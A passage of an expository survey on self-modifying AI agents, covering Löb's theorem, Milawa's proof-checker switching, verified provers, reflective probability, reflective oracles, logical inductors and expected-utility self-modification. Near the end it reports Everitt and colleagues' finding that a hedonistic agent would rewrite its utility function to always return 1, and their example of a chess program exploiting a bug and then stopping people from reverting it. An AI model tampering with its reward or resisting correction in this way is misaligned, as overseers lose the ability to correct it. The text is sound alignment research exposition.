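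F cannot, however, prove that the new checker is sound. Suppose F could prove "if the new checker proves S, then S" for every sentence S. F can also prove, by comparing the two programs, that the new checker accepts everything F proves. F would therefore prove its own soundness schema, which Löb's theorem rules out.

For this reason the fidelity claim doesn't fill the gap in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's derivation. Suppose the pump program could install a successor with a faster checker. It can prove that whenever the successor finds a proof that an action achieves the goal, F has such a proof as well, but it still can't conclude that the action achieves the goal.

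Milawa never has to draw that conclusion inside its logic. When the new checker accepts a proof of S, the kernel adds S to its list of theorems. Davis wrote that rule into the kernel because he was already convinced that Milawa's logic is sound, and his thesis gives an ordinary mathematical argument for this.

His judgment matters because a logic can be consistent and still allow a disastrous switch. Suppose F is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. F is consistent, but it proves that every sentence has a proof in F. So it proves the fidelity claim for every checker, including one that accepts 0 = 1. If a kernel based on F switched to that checker, it would accept a contradiction.

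Milawa also can't prove that its rule for switching checkers is safe. It would have to prove that, for every checker C, if F proves C's fidelity claim, the claim is true.

1. Let C accept a single object, whose conclusion is 0 = 1.
2. C's fidelity claim then amounts to "F proves 0 = 1". Call this sentence I.
3. To approve the rule in this case, F would have to prove "if F proves I, then I".
4. By Löb's theorem, F can do this only if it proves I, which means proving its own inconsistency. A sound F doesn't.

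So the obstacle remains, but it affects only a system that has to justify the rule, and Milawa can follow the rule without justifying it. Milawa can also keep switching checkers forever without the loss of strength that limits a numbered hierarchy of theories, because every new checker is compared with the same Level 1.

This also prevents a successor from adopting a new axiom that would let it prove more about the old subject matter, though it can still find proofs faster. The kernel can't replace the part of itself that handles switches, because that code uses Lisp operations outside Milawa's logic.

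### Provers checked for soundness

In the thesis, trust in Level 11 depends on trust in the kernel. The *Milawa* page in ACL2's documentation notes that the thesis at some level assumes the kernel is correct. Davis and Myreen later proved the kernel correct using another prover, HOL4. HOL4 uses higher-order logic (HOL), which can generalize over sets and functions as well as individual objects. HOL is strong enough to define truth for Milawa's logic, which, by Tarski's theorem, requires a richer language than Milawa's own.

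Davis and Myreen proved in HOL4 that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's 1,700 lines of code follow that logic, and that Jitawa, a Lisp system built for the purpose, runs the code correctly on a model of an x86 processor. Jitawa consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code and an unverified 200-line C program. Together, the results imply that Milawa will never prove a false statement, however anyone uses the switch command. HOL4 can therefore justify the rule that Milawa has to assume without proof, but anyone relying on this result has to trust HOL4.

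HOL Light is another prover for higher-order logic, with a kernel of only about 400 lines. According to Davis, John Harrison used HOL Light to analyze a close copy of its own implementation. Using an extra axiom about sets, he proved the copy consistent, but without that axiom he could prove this only for a version with the axiom of infinity removed.

Either the prover had to become stronger or its target had to become weaker, as Gödel's theorem predicts. A model of HOL has to collect all of HOL's types in one place. These include the natural numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those sets, and so on, and none of HOL's own types is large enough to hold them all. The extra axiom supplies a larger one. If the target lacks the axiom of infinity, its types can all be finite, and ordinary HOL has room for the model.

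Davis mentions a similar case in which Bruno Barras used the prover Coq to verify properties of a logic called the Calculus of Constructions. Coq itself is based on a stronger logic.

Kumar (2016) brought this work closer to software that people can run, with a verified kernel for HOL and a verified compiler for the programming language CakeML. The soundness proof for HOL is itself carried out in HOL4, so it also has to assume that a large enough universe of sets exists, which HOL can't prove.

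Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar apply the same idea to self-modifying agents in "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (2015). They assume a large cardinal, an infinite size that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove to exist, and use it to build a model of HOL inside HOL4. HOL4 can then prove statements of the form "if HOL proves S, then S". This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because "HOL proves S" refers to HOL without the new assumption. They assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals to cover systems that replace themselves.

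A prover can show that a new component is sound without a stronger assumption if the component handles a small enough language. Amine Chaieb and Tobias Nipkow wrote a procedure for arithmetic with addition but no multiplication and verified it in the prover Isabelle/HOL. They defined a function that takes a coded formula and returns its meaning, then proved that their procedure never changes that meaning. This function defines truth, in Tarski's sense, for a limited language. Davis says the procedure was reportedly 200 times faster than an equivalent one that spelled out every step. So if the pump program's successor changes only how it handles arithmetic conditions of this kind, the present program can prove the change sound, and a small truth definition is a convenient way to do it.

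### Easy successors and the millionth successor

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on AI and verification, argued in a 2013 online exchange with Fallenstein that the Löbian obstacle was the wrong problem to study. He granted that nobody can verify every possible successor, but said that an agent can choose a successor whose behavior is easy to verify.

Steinhardt proposed dividing the world's possible states into a finite number of regions. For the reservoir, the regions might be "low", "middle", "high" and "overflowing". An arrow connects one region to another if the draft program could move the water from some level in the first to some level in the second. If no path of arrows leads from the present region to "overflowing", the draft is safe. The method will reject some safe drafts, because a path of arrows may not match any real sequence of water levels, but checking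 the paths is easy. He also suggested that the agent could simply require a proof of safety with each change.

Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work started from requiring a proof with each change, and that undecidability had never been the concern. Steinhardt would presumably trust the first program because it accepts only changes that it has proved safe, so whatever replaces it will be safe. Fallenstein wanted the program to be able to reason in the same way about its successors.

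Fallenstein's example was a series of AIs in which each builds the next. The 999,999th, which builds the millionth, is far more intelligent than the people who started the series and uses design principles they don't understand. Neither those people nor the first AI can examine the millionth in detail, so they can trust it only because each AI in the series builds only safe ones.

Steinhardt wanted a concrete case where Löb's theorem causes a problem. Everything he knew from program analysis suggested that it wouldn't, and he doubted that human reasoning runs into it. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, because nobody could write down a general AI of any kind, let alone one that rewrites itself.

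Another participant imagined a robot arm that bakes cakes inside a box. The box also contains a button that kills a puppy, and a flawless safety module blocks any action that has a non-negligible chance of pressing it. The robot is then able to edit its own code, and it proposes to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one. The participant asked whether the safety module would generally object.

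Milawa suggests that it needn't. Davis verified one change of this kind when he proved that a fast rewriter gives the same results as a slow one that records its steps. He also chose successors as Steinhardt recommended, looking at each level for rules that would shorten later proofs and that the current checker could verify without too much trouble. When a proof for Level 6 became unmanageable, reaching 78 billion conses in one attempt, he restated the theorem so that a troublesome set of cases stayed hidden inside one function, which reduced the proof to 0.76 billion conses.

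But Milawa also gives Fallenstein some support. Davis could not produce a Level 1 proof of the whole prover's fidelity. People trust Level 11 because Level 10 accepted the proof of its fidelity, and they trust Level 10 because of Level 9, so the trust does depend on how each checker came about. In principle the chain could continue to a millionth checker that no human understands. If Milawa's logic is sound, every checker the kernel installs will be faithful to Level 1.

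Someone outside the system has to make that last argument, because Milawa can't justify its own rule for switching proof checkers. **The dispute therefore depends on whether an agent must justify its rule for accepting successors or only follow it.** The builder of a pump program with a fixed goal and logic could adopt Milawa's rule and leave the justification to people. That won't work if the agent may rewrite the rule, or if it accepts a successor only after proving that doing so achieves its goal.

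Milawa is also an easy case in ways that favor Steinhardt. One person designed all eleven checkers and planned the proofs in ACL2 before Milawa checked them. The condition for success was an exact statement about strings of symbols. Fallenstein had in mind an AI that finds new uses for materials it discovers in the world, and nobody has defined with comparable precision what it would mean for that AI to remain safe.

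### Proofs and statistical guarantees

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei questioning MIRI's leaders about their plans. Steinhardt raised a related disagreement there, as he thought Yudkowsky was asking for some kind of theorem prover where statistical testing might be enough.

Yudkowsky replied that he trusted statistical guarantees only under the conditions they cover. If someone draws a thousand items from a well-mixed barrel and none is defective, he would accept that the next is very unlikely to be defective. But if a self-modifying system succeeds in a thousand simulations and is then used in the real world, that use is not another draw from the same barrel. A much more intelligent successor would also face conditions that no earlier test had included, and a bad change to the code could permanently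 alter the system's goals.

Steinhardt doubted that a working system would be so fragile. He argued that the brain has no small core that makes the decisions, and that if it loses a part, the rest keeps working. He also argued that a program that blindly repeated whatever had succeeded before would not work very well. Yudkowsky answered that brains do go wrong outside the conditions they evolved for, and that people can't edit their own code.

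Milawa doesn't have the robustness that Steinhardt described. If a checker accepts a contradiction, every sentence follows from it. A checker with a flaw in one rarely used rule might handle a thousand recorded proofs correctly and then fail completely on the next, so testing on past proofs gives little assurance about later ones. Proof suits this kind of program well, but a pump scheduler tolerates errors much better because an occasional mistake only wastes some water.

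Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would use a statistically trained vision system if a company such as Google sold one. Yudkowsky was mostly comfortable with that, as long as the system only interpreted images and had no control over self-modification. He also said that if one part of an AI only has to supply proofs, it doesn't matter what produces them, unless the producer is a hostile superintelligence that can escape its confinement.

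Milawa works this way. Its users search for proofs with an unverified interface that lets them skip steps and add any axiom they like. This does not endanger the result, because the kernel checks the finished proof. The pump program could likewise use a learned model to suggest schedules, as long as a checker examined each one before any valve moved.

Even Milawa's proofs need some testing, since no proof can guarantee that a physical computer follows its instructions. Davis ran his checks on different machines to reduce the chance that they all shared the same fault. Davis and Myreen think a prover like ACL2, whose developers rely mainly on testing and review, is probably much more reliable than people checking the same long proofs by hand, even if it has a few obscure bugs.

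## Probabilistic truth predicates and logical inductors

Milawa either accepts a proof or rejects it. A pump program may also have to act on mathematical claims it has had no time to prove, such as what a slow simulation will output, and it could give these claims probabilities. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that probabilities also offer a way around Tarski's theorem. MIRI's post announcing their work, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), calls this a "loophole". A language can't contain its own truth predicate, but they showed that it can contain a symbol for a probability function over all its own sentences. By 2016, researchers at MIRI had an algorithm, the logical inductor, with a similar property and no truth predicate.

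### A probability for every sentence

The 2013 paper, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", considers functions P that give every sentence a number from 0 to 1. P is coherent if it gives logically equivalent sentences the same number, gives logical truths 1, and satisfies

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

for all sentences A and B. A coherent P that also gives probability 1 to the axioms of a theory F works like a lottery over complete descriptions of a world in which F holds. To run the lottery, go through all the sentences in order and add either the sentence or its negation, using the odds that P gives in light of what is already there. P(A) is the chance that the finished description contains A.

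The language also has a symbol Pr, which is meant to stand for P. Coherence alone doesn't make the two match, since a coherent P could give A probability 1 and also give probability 1 to "Pr(A) = 0". Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reflection principle, for all sentences A and rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < Pr(A) < b") = 1.

The system is certain of its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but it can't always be certain of their exact values. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the system would be certain that Pr(G) < 1, which is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1. P(G) must therefore be 1, but the system can't be certain of this, because it would then be certain that G is false, and P(G) would be 0.

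The strict inequalities leave room for an answer. Let H be equivalent to "Pr(H) < 0.3", or informally, "my probability is below 0.3".

1. Suppose P(H) > 0.3. Then the system is certain that Pr(H) > 0.3, so it is certain that H is false. That makes P(H) = 0, a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(H) < 0.3. Then the system is certain that Pr(H) < 0.3, which is H. That makes P(H) = 1, a contradiction.
3. So P(H) is exactly 0.3.

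No contradiction follows from line 3, because the principle applies only to intervals that have 0.3 strictly inside them. The system is certain that Pr(H) lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and between any closer limits on either side of 0.3, but it is unsure whether Pr(H) is below 0.3. It gives probability 0.3 to Pr(H) being very slightly below 0.3, since H is the statement that Pr(H) is below 0.3, and probability 0.7 to Pr(H) being exactly 0.3 or very slightly above.

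### Why such a function exists

The proof that some P satisfies the principle for every sentence at once uses a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is about functions that take a point and return a set of points. Under certain conditions, the theorem guarantees that some point belongs to the set that the function returns for it.

1. Let C be the set of coherent functions that give probability 1 to F's axioms, which don't mention Pr. C is compact, which here means roughly that it has no missing edges, and any weighted average of two members of C is also in C.
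2. For each P in C, list every true statement of the form a < P(A) < b, and write Pr in place of P. Let f(P) be the set of functions in C that give probability 1 to everything on this list.
3. f(P) is never empty. Take a model of F, interpret Pr as P, and give probability 1 to whatever holds there. A weighted average of two members of f(P) is also a member.
4. Suppose that P₁, P₂, … converge to P, that each Qₙ is in f(Pₙ), and that Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q. If a < P(A) < b, then a < Pₙ(A) < b for all large n. Each of those Qₙ gives probability 1 to "a < Pr(A) < b", and so does Q. So Q is in f(P).
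5. Kakutani's theorem therefore applies, and some P is in f(P). This P is certain of everything on its own list, which is the reflection principle.

Line 4 depends on the strict inequalities. Numbers above 0.3 can converge to 0.3, so the limit can satisfy "at most 0.3" even though none of the numbers do, and the argument fails if the intervals include their endpoints.

### What the result leaves out

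The proof shows that P exists without giving a way to compute it, and no program could. A forum post, *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, makes this point about every probability assignment that is coherent in first-order logic. For a theory like F, a program that computed P to within 0.1 could sort sentences into a "likely" pile that includes all of F's theorems and an "unlikely" pile that includes everything F refutes. Let D be a sentence that F proves equivalent to "the program puts D in the unlikely pile". If the program does put D there, F can prove it by writing out the run, so F proves D, and D should have gone in the likely pile. If it doesn't, F can prove that too, so F refutes D, and D should have gone in the unlikely pile.

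The result also gives less than the T-schema would. The reflection principle is a fact about P that people prove in a metalanguage, and the system can't fully adopt it. Suppose the system were certain that Pr is coherent and that the principle holds of Pr, meaning that for all A, a and b, if a < Pr(A) < b then Pr("a < Pr(A) < b") = 1. The sentence G, which is equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1", would then lead to a contradiction again.

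1. The system can reason that if Pr(G) < 1, then Pr("Pr(G) < 1") = 1, and so Pr(G) = 1. So it is certain that Pr(G) = 1.
2. It is therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) = 0.
3. By the reflection principle for P, it is certain that Pr(G) < 0.5, which contradicts line 1.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, strengthens this. If P satisfies the reflection principle, it must assign probability zero to Pr being coherent and also obeying the principle. The post came out of an attempt to build a system that started with a small probability for its own reflection principle and gained reflective power by repeatedly conditioning on it. This can't work if the starting probability is zero, because conditioning requires a positive probability.

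Another post, *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, traces a further problem, with how P treats numbers, to G. P(G) has to be 1, so P assigns probability 1 to Pr(G) < 1. It also assigns probability 1 to Pr(G) > 0.9, Pr(G) > 0.99, and so on. If P is countably additive, it must assign probability 1 to all these statements being true together, which would put Pr(G) below 1 by less than any ordinary fraction. That requires a non-standard number, so P gives probability zero to every theory that describes only the ordinary numbers. A theorem that Yudkowsky wrote up after a MIRI workshop in December 2013 shows that endless chains of agents that fully trust their successors have the same defect. In the probabilistic case, a measure on standard theories alone can produce the same probabilities if it is only finitely additive, because then only finitely many of the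 statements at a time must be true together with probability 1.

For a self-modifying agent, the missing general statement matters more than the odd numbers. The pump program needs to conclude that whatever its successor considers likely is likely, but the 2013 system provides certainty only for each sentence separately. The system is also vulnerable to the procrastination paradox, in which every agent leaves pressing the button to the next one.

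### Logics of self-referential probability

Philosophers had been working on related questions. Leitgeb's *On the Probabilistic Convention T* (2008) turns the T-schema into a rule about belief, on which a rational person gives "A is true" the same probability as A. The rule is consistent for a language with its own truth predicate, provided the probabilities are only finitely additive. One can connect it to the revision theory of truth, in which one guesses which sentences are true, works out which would be true given that guess, and repeats. The liar sentence switches between true and false each round, so it is true half the time.

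In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) look for a minimal set of axioms for a probability predicate that applies to sentences about itself. They use the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not", plus a rule that anything the system proves has probability 1. Sentences of pure mathematics get probability 1 if and only if they are true, so these axioms describe someone who is never unsure about arithmetic. The axioms are conservative, meaning they prove no new mathematics. A countably additive version does prove new mathematics, but for some property it proves separately that 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number has it, and also proves that some number lacks it. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as a contradiction.

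Even the minimal axioms allow a system little knowledge of its own probabilities. They become inconsistent if one adds "if Pr(A) = 1, then Pr("Pr(A) = 1") = 1", or the corresponding statement for probabilities below 1. The converse of the first statement can be added consistently. The 2013 reflection principle avoids the inconsistency because it isn't an axiom, so the system never has to become certain of it.

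One of their results bears directly on trust in a successor. Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that a rational person's present probability for A, given that their later probability for A will be a, should also be a. There is a well-known objection to this as a rule for people, since someone who expects to take a drug tomorrow that makes them confident they can fly shouldn't trust that confidence today. But suppose no drug is involved and no new evidence arrives, so that the later probabilities are the same as the present ones. The rule becomes

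Pr(A given that Pr(A) = a) = a, whenever Pr("Pr(A) = a") is above zero.

Van Fraassen thought that this part, at least, was uncontroversial. It contradicts the minimal axioms.

1. Take G again, equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1", and suppose Pr("Pr(G) = 1") is above zero. The rule gives G probability 1 given that Pr(G) = 1. But G is false in that case, so this is impossible.
2. So Pr("Pr(G) = 1") = 0. Since "Pr(G) = 1" is equivalent to "not G", Pr(not G) = 0 and Pr(G) = 1.
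3. The system has now proved that Pr(G) = 1, so it must give "Pr(G) = 1" probability 1, which contradicts line 2.

Schechter's *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* derives a similar paradox from a much weaker rule of this kind. So an agent can't simply adopt exact trust in its own probabilities as an axiom and extend that trust to its successors.

Campbell-Moore, in *How to express self-referential probability*, avoids the paradoxes by letting some probabilities stay unsettled. She adapts Saul Kripke's method for truth. Kripke begins with no sentence settled as true or false, settles whatever follows from the facts, then settles sentences about the truth of those sentences, and continues until nothing changes. The liar sentence is never settled by this process. Campbell-Moore's version starts with a set of possible situations and the weight an agent gives each. At each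 stage, the weights of the situations in which a sentence is settled limit its probability. An ordinary sentence can end up with a single value, but "my probability is below 0.3" ends up only with the range from 0 to 1.

She also argues for stating self-knowledge with a truth predicate. The principle "if Pr(A) is at least 0.9, then the agent is certain that Pr(A) is at least 0.9" becomes "if it is true that Pr(A) is at least 0.9, then the agent is certain that this is true". Paradoxical sentences no longer break the principle, because the truth predicate doesn't settle them. A probability symbol alone can't avoid the paradoxes this way.

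But a pump program can't base a decision on a range from 0 to 1. In the passage MIRI published, Christiano and colleagues object to leaving sentences undefined because nothing limits how many there will be, and the language has no way to test for them. Many harmless sentences about the system itself would be undefined. Their approach gives every sentence a single probability.

### Reflective oracles

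The next step at MIRI was to move from sentences to programs. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. Its questions are about programs that can flip coins and can consult the same oracle. Given a program M and a number p:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers "yes".
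- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers "no".
- Otherwise, it may answer at random, with any odds.

Let N be a program that queries the oracle about whether N outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If N's probability of outputting 1 were above 0.3, the oracle would always answer "yes" and N would never output 1. If it were below 0.3, the oracle would always answer "no" and N would always output 1. Both cases are contradictions, so the probability is exactly 0.3, and the oracle has to answer "yes" 70 percent of the time. N is analogous to the sentence H, but the oracle's random answer replaces the uncertainty about tiny differences. A fixed-point argument again shows that such an oracle exists.

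Game theory also uses randomization at the threshold to handle players who predict each other. Suppose two pump stations share a pipe. One operator wants to pump only when the other does, while the other wants to pump alone. No definite prediction of both can be right, because one of them would then do better by switching. If each pumps with probability one half, neither gains by changing. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others. Players that use a reflective oracle to predict one another can reach such equilibria, and apart from their access to the oracle, they are ordinary programs in the world they reason about.

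A later paper, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), uses these oracles to solve an old problem about learning in games. A player who learns by Bayesian updating starts with a class of strategies the opponent might be using, and may never learn the opponent's actual strategy if it isn't in that class. If the opponent also learns this way, the class has to contain strategies based on reasoning about the whole class. The paper constructs such a class for every computable game, and some of its strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, to within a chosen margin, even when the players don't know the game they are playing. The strategies are limit-computable, which means a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but without any signal that it has settled.

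The oracles don't solve the problem of trust either. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers an endless line of agents, each of which must press a button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that some later agent will press it, and may otherwise do as it likes. Suppose the oracle gave a probability below 1 to "agent 5 or a later agent presses". Then it would also give a probability below 1 to "agent 6 or a later agent presses", so agent 5 would have to press, and the first probability should have been 1. The oracle must therefore assign probability 1 at every step to someone pressing, so no agent is required to press, and it is consistent that none ever does. The post reports Fallenstein's suggestion to allow only goals that sufficiently late actions barely affect, as with an agent that discounts later rewards.

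### Beliefs as prices in a market

An agent that runs on a computer needs probabilities that a program can compute, so they can't be fully coherent, but the agent can improve them as it proves more. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes the state of research shortly before logical induction. A good reasoner should respect logical relations between claims before it has proved or refuted them. It should also follow observed patterns. For example, after seeing that the digits of pi tend to be evenly spread, it should assign a probability of about 10 percent to "the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7". The researchers could achieve either property alone but found it difficult to achieve both together.

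Scott Garrabrant and colleagues achieved both in "Logical Induction" (2016) by treating probabilities as prices. Each day, their algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 for each of a finite number of sentences, and that price is the sentence's probability. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence turns out to hold and 0 otherwise. A separate program lists theorems of F as it proves them.

Traders are programs that buy and sell shares. Each trader must be efficient, meaning it computes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders must also depend continuously on the day's prices, so a small enough change in a price changes an order only slightly.

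On a given day, a trader's shares have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem listed by then true. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and all such assignments, its losses stay within some fixed limit while its gains have no limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits them.

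This condition has many consequences. One is that the prices of A and "not A" must come to add up to 1. If both stayed at 0.4, a trader could buy one share of each every day for 0.8 and gain 0.2 a day without risk, since exactly one of them pays 1 in every assignment. Similarly, if the market priced every claim that a particular digit of pi is a 7 at 0.5, traders would sell those shares and profit as the digits were computed.

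### How the algorithm defeats every trader

The algorithm can list all the efficient traders, but there are infinitely many and it can't determine which are good. It combines them into one large trader and sets prices at which that trader makes almost no profit.

1. On day n, consider the first n traders on the list. Make several copies of each, with different budgets, and scale down a copy's orders whenever it could otherwise lose more than its budget. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so some copy of it has a budget large enough never to interfere.
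2. Add up the copies' orders, with weights small enough to keep their total possible loss limited.
3. For any set of prices, adjust each one by adding the combined trader's net demand for that sentence, then cut off the result at 0 and 1. Demand is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment.
4. At those prices, the combined trader can't profit. If a price is strictly between 0 and 1, net demand is zero. If the price is 1, the trader may buy, but it pays as much as the share could ever return. If the price is 0, it may sell, but it receives nothing.
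5. The algorithm searches for rational prices close enough to these that the combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ on day n. Its gains over all days therefore add up to no more than 1.

If some trader exploited the market, one of its copies would make unlimited gains. The other copies' losses are limited, so the combined trader would make unlimited gains too, which line 5 rules out.

### Paradoxes and self-knowledge

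F can describe any computation, including the one that sets the prices. So for each day n there is a sentence Hₙ that is equivalent to "the price of Hₙ on day n is below 0.3". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical inductors, explains that the prices of these sentences converge to 0.3. If the price of Hₙ on day n were above 0.35 for infinitely many n, Hₙ would be false for those n, and a trader could profit by selling. If it were below 0.25 for infinitely many n, Hₙ would be true for those n, and a trader could profit by buying.

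A trader could profit whatever happened by buying when the price is below 0.3 and selling otherwise. The continuity rule excludes this trader because its orders jump at 0.3. The strict inequalities in the reflection principle and the random answers of the oracle also avoid an exact comparison between a probability and a threshold. Giving up that comparison allows all three systems to have consistent beliefs about self-referential claims.

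A "self-knowledge" theorem also covers sentences that aren't paradoxical. It applies to any series of sentences and limits that a program can produce efficiently. If the day-n price of the nth sentence is inside its limits by more than a small margin, which may shrink to zero over time, the price of the statement that it is inside them approaches 1. If the price is outside the limits by more than the margin, the price of that statement approaches 0. This is close to the 2013 reflection principle, except that a program now computes the probabilities and the certainty comes only in the long run.

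### Trust in later beliefs

The theorem most relevant to self-modification concerns how the market on day n prices claims about its own prices on a later day, f(n). By then the market will have done more computation and received more theorems, so the later market is a simple case of a more capable future version. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares had argued that an agent needs to reason reliably about later versions of itself that may be far more intelligent.

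Let Aₙ be a sentence, such as "schedule n keeps the simulated tank from overflowing", and let p be a probability. Let Cₙ measure whether the later price of Aₙ is above p. It is 0 if the price is p or less, rises steadily as the price goes from p to p + δ, and is 1 from there on, where δ is a small positive number. Write 1(Aₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if Aₙ holds and 0 otherwise, and Eₙ for the market's expected value on day n. The self-trust theorem states that

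Eₙ[1(Aₙ) · Cₙ] ≥ p · Eₙ[Cₙ] − εₙ,

where the error εₙ approaches zero as n grows. Suppose the market gives a one-half chance that its later price for Aₙ will be well above 0.9, and almost no chance that the price will be only slightly above. Then it must give at least about 0.45 to "Aₙ holds and the later price is above 0.9". In other words, given that it will later be at least 90 percent confident, it is at least about 90 percent confident now.

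Again, this holds because a trader would otherwise profit. If the left side stayed well below p · Eₙ[Cₙ], the combination 1(Aₙ) · Cₙ − p · Cₙ would have a negative price, so a trader would be paid to take it. On day f(n), the market prices Cₙ at roughly its true value. If Cₙ is 0, the combination is worth nothing and the trader keeps the payment. If Cₙ is positive, the price of Aₙ is above p, so the trader can sell the combination for about zero or more.

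The self-trust theorem corresponds to the soundness schema, but replaces provability with a later probability and a definite conclusion with an expectation. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the market never asserts that its later beliefs will be correct. The self-trust theorem also holds for the sentence that made van Fraassen's rule fail. Let Aₙ be "the later price of Aₙ is below p". Then Aₙ is false whenever Cₙ is above zero, so the left side of the inequality is zero, and the inequality holds only if Eₙ[Cₙ] approaches zero. It does, because the later price settles at about p, where the gradual measure Cₙ is close to 0. The inequality would fail if Cₙ had a sharp cutoff at p.

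The trust is limited in other ways. If the market assigns a very low probability to its later price being above p, both sides are close to zero and the theorem gives almost no information. The theorem also covers only later prices of the same algorithm, not those of a successor with new code for setting prices. How an agent should choose actions based on such probabilities is a further problem.

### What holds only in the limit

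All these guarantees are asymptotic. If the first million days of prices were replaced with arbitrary numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor, since no trader can gain more than a finite amount in that time. A builder therefore can't infer from the theorems that any price on a particular day is reasonable.

A program also can't calculate, in general, how long to wait for a sentence's price to settle near its final value. Garrabrant and colleagues show that each sentence's price converges and that the final prices are coherent. If a program could calculate, for every sentence, a day after which its price stays within 0.1 of the final one, it could compute a coherent P to within 0.1. The sentence D, about the likely and unlikely piles, shows that this is impossible. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use, because each day it has to search for prices that balance the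 orders of a growing number of traders.

For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "F has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) characters" approaches 1. So a logical inductor based on F learns to rely on F over any such range, even when it could not check all those proofs. Cons(F) is the statement that F has no proof of a contradiction of any length. F cannot prove Cons(F), by Gödel's second theorem, and cannot refute it either, assuming that F does not falsely prove that a contradiction exists. The price of Cons(F) therefore approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1, so the inductor never becomes certain that F is consistent.

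### Whether truth drops out

The definition of a logical inductor supports the computational view. It is stated in terms of a program that sets prices, a program that lists theorems, and traders with limited time. The phrase "pays 1 if A turns out to hold" is informal, because the definition refers only to assignments that agree with the theorems listed so far. The definition doesn't require an account of what makes an undecidable sentence true, and the algorithm contains neither a truth predicate nor an account of reference.

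People who think AI needs a theory of truth can point out that the 2013 paper began with Tarski's theorem, and that its reflection principle reappears in approximate form as a theorem about a logical inductor's prices. But a result can be useful without depending on the question that led to it. The trading criterion also draws on a separate argument, that a rational person's probabilities shouldn't allow a bookmaker to offer them bets that guarantee a loss. Someone who knew only that argument could have written down the criterion, although they are less likely to have thought of testing it on a sentence about its own price.

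That test has a practical use, whatever its origin. A builder has a reason to choose traders with continuous orders over traders with sharp cutoffs, because a trader with a sharp cutoff can exploit any prices. The reason comes from self-reference, which can be stated in terms of programs and prices.

Reference is harder to leave out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* makes explicit that a sentence about the market's own price contains the source code of the program that computes it. The self-knowledge and self-trust theorems require that code to describe the program that is actually running. Suppose the pump program replaces its price-setting algorithm with a faster one but leaves the old code in the definition of "my price tomorrow". The phrase would then refer to the old algorithm's prices, even if the new algorithm satisfied the trading criterion perfectly and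 learned a great deal about them.

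## Agents that judge successors by expected utility

A logical inductor produces probabilities, but an agent also needs a rule for turning them into actions. The usual rule is to maximize expected utility. An agent with this rule can treat installing a successor like any other action. It estimates how well things will go if it installs the successor and if it doesn't, and takes the option with the higher estimate. It needs neither a proof that this option is better nor a truth predicate. Fallenstein and Soares's agent also compared expected utilities, but it acted only on a proof of the comparison.

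### Three ways to score the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked whether such an agent would change its own goals if it could. To make self-modification as easy as possible, they gave each action two parts: one affects the world, such as opening a valve, and the other chooses the agent's next utility function or next policy. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of actions and observations. A utility function gives each step a score from 0 to 1. The agent multiplies a score k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ).

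The builder has to choose which utility function the agent uses to evaluate the future, and whether the agent foresees how changes to itself will affect its later actions. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent that differ in these choices.

- **Hedonistic:** the agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have chosen by then.
- **Ignorant:** the agent scores every step with its present utility function, but predicts its actions as if its present policy will go on choosing them.
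- **Realistic:** the agent scores every step with its present utility function, and predicts its actions from whichever policy will actually be in place.

Suppose γ is 0.9, so the best possible total is 10. The pump program's expected score is 0.95 a day if it keeps its present utility function. It could instead adopt one that is always 1. The water's destination would then make no difference to its utility from tomorrow, and it would score only 0.2 a day by its present function.

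| Agent | Expected total if it keeps its goal | Expected total if it switches to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9.5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Realistic | 9.5 | 2.75 |

The hedonistic agent switches to a new utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy scores higher for such an agent than one that sets its utility to 1 in all circumstances. They imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface, types a command that makes its utility function return 1, and from then on only has to stop people from changing it back. The result holds even if the agent correctly predicts its later actions.

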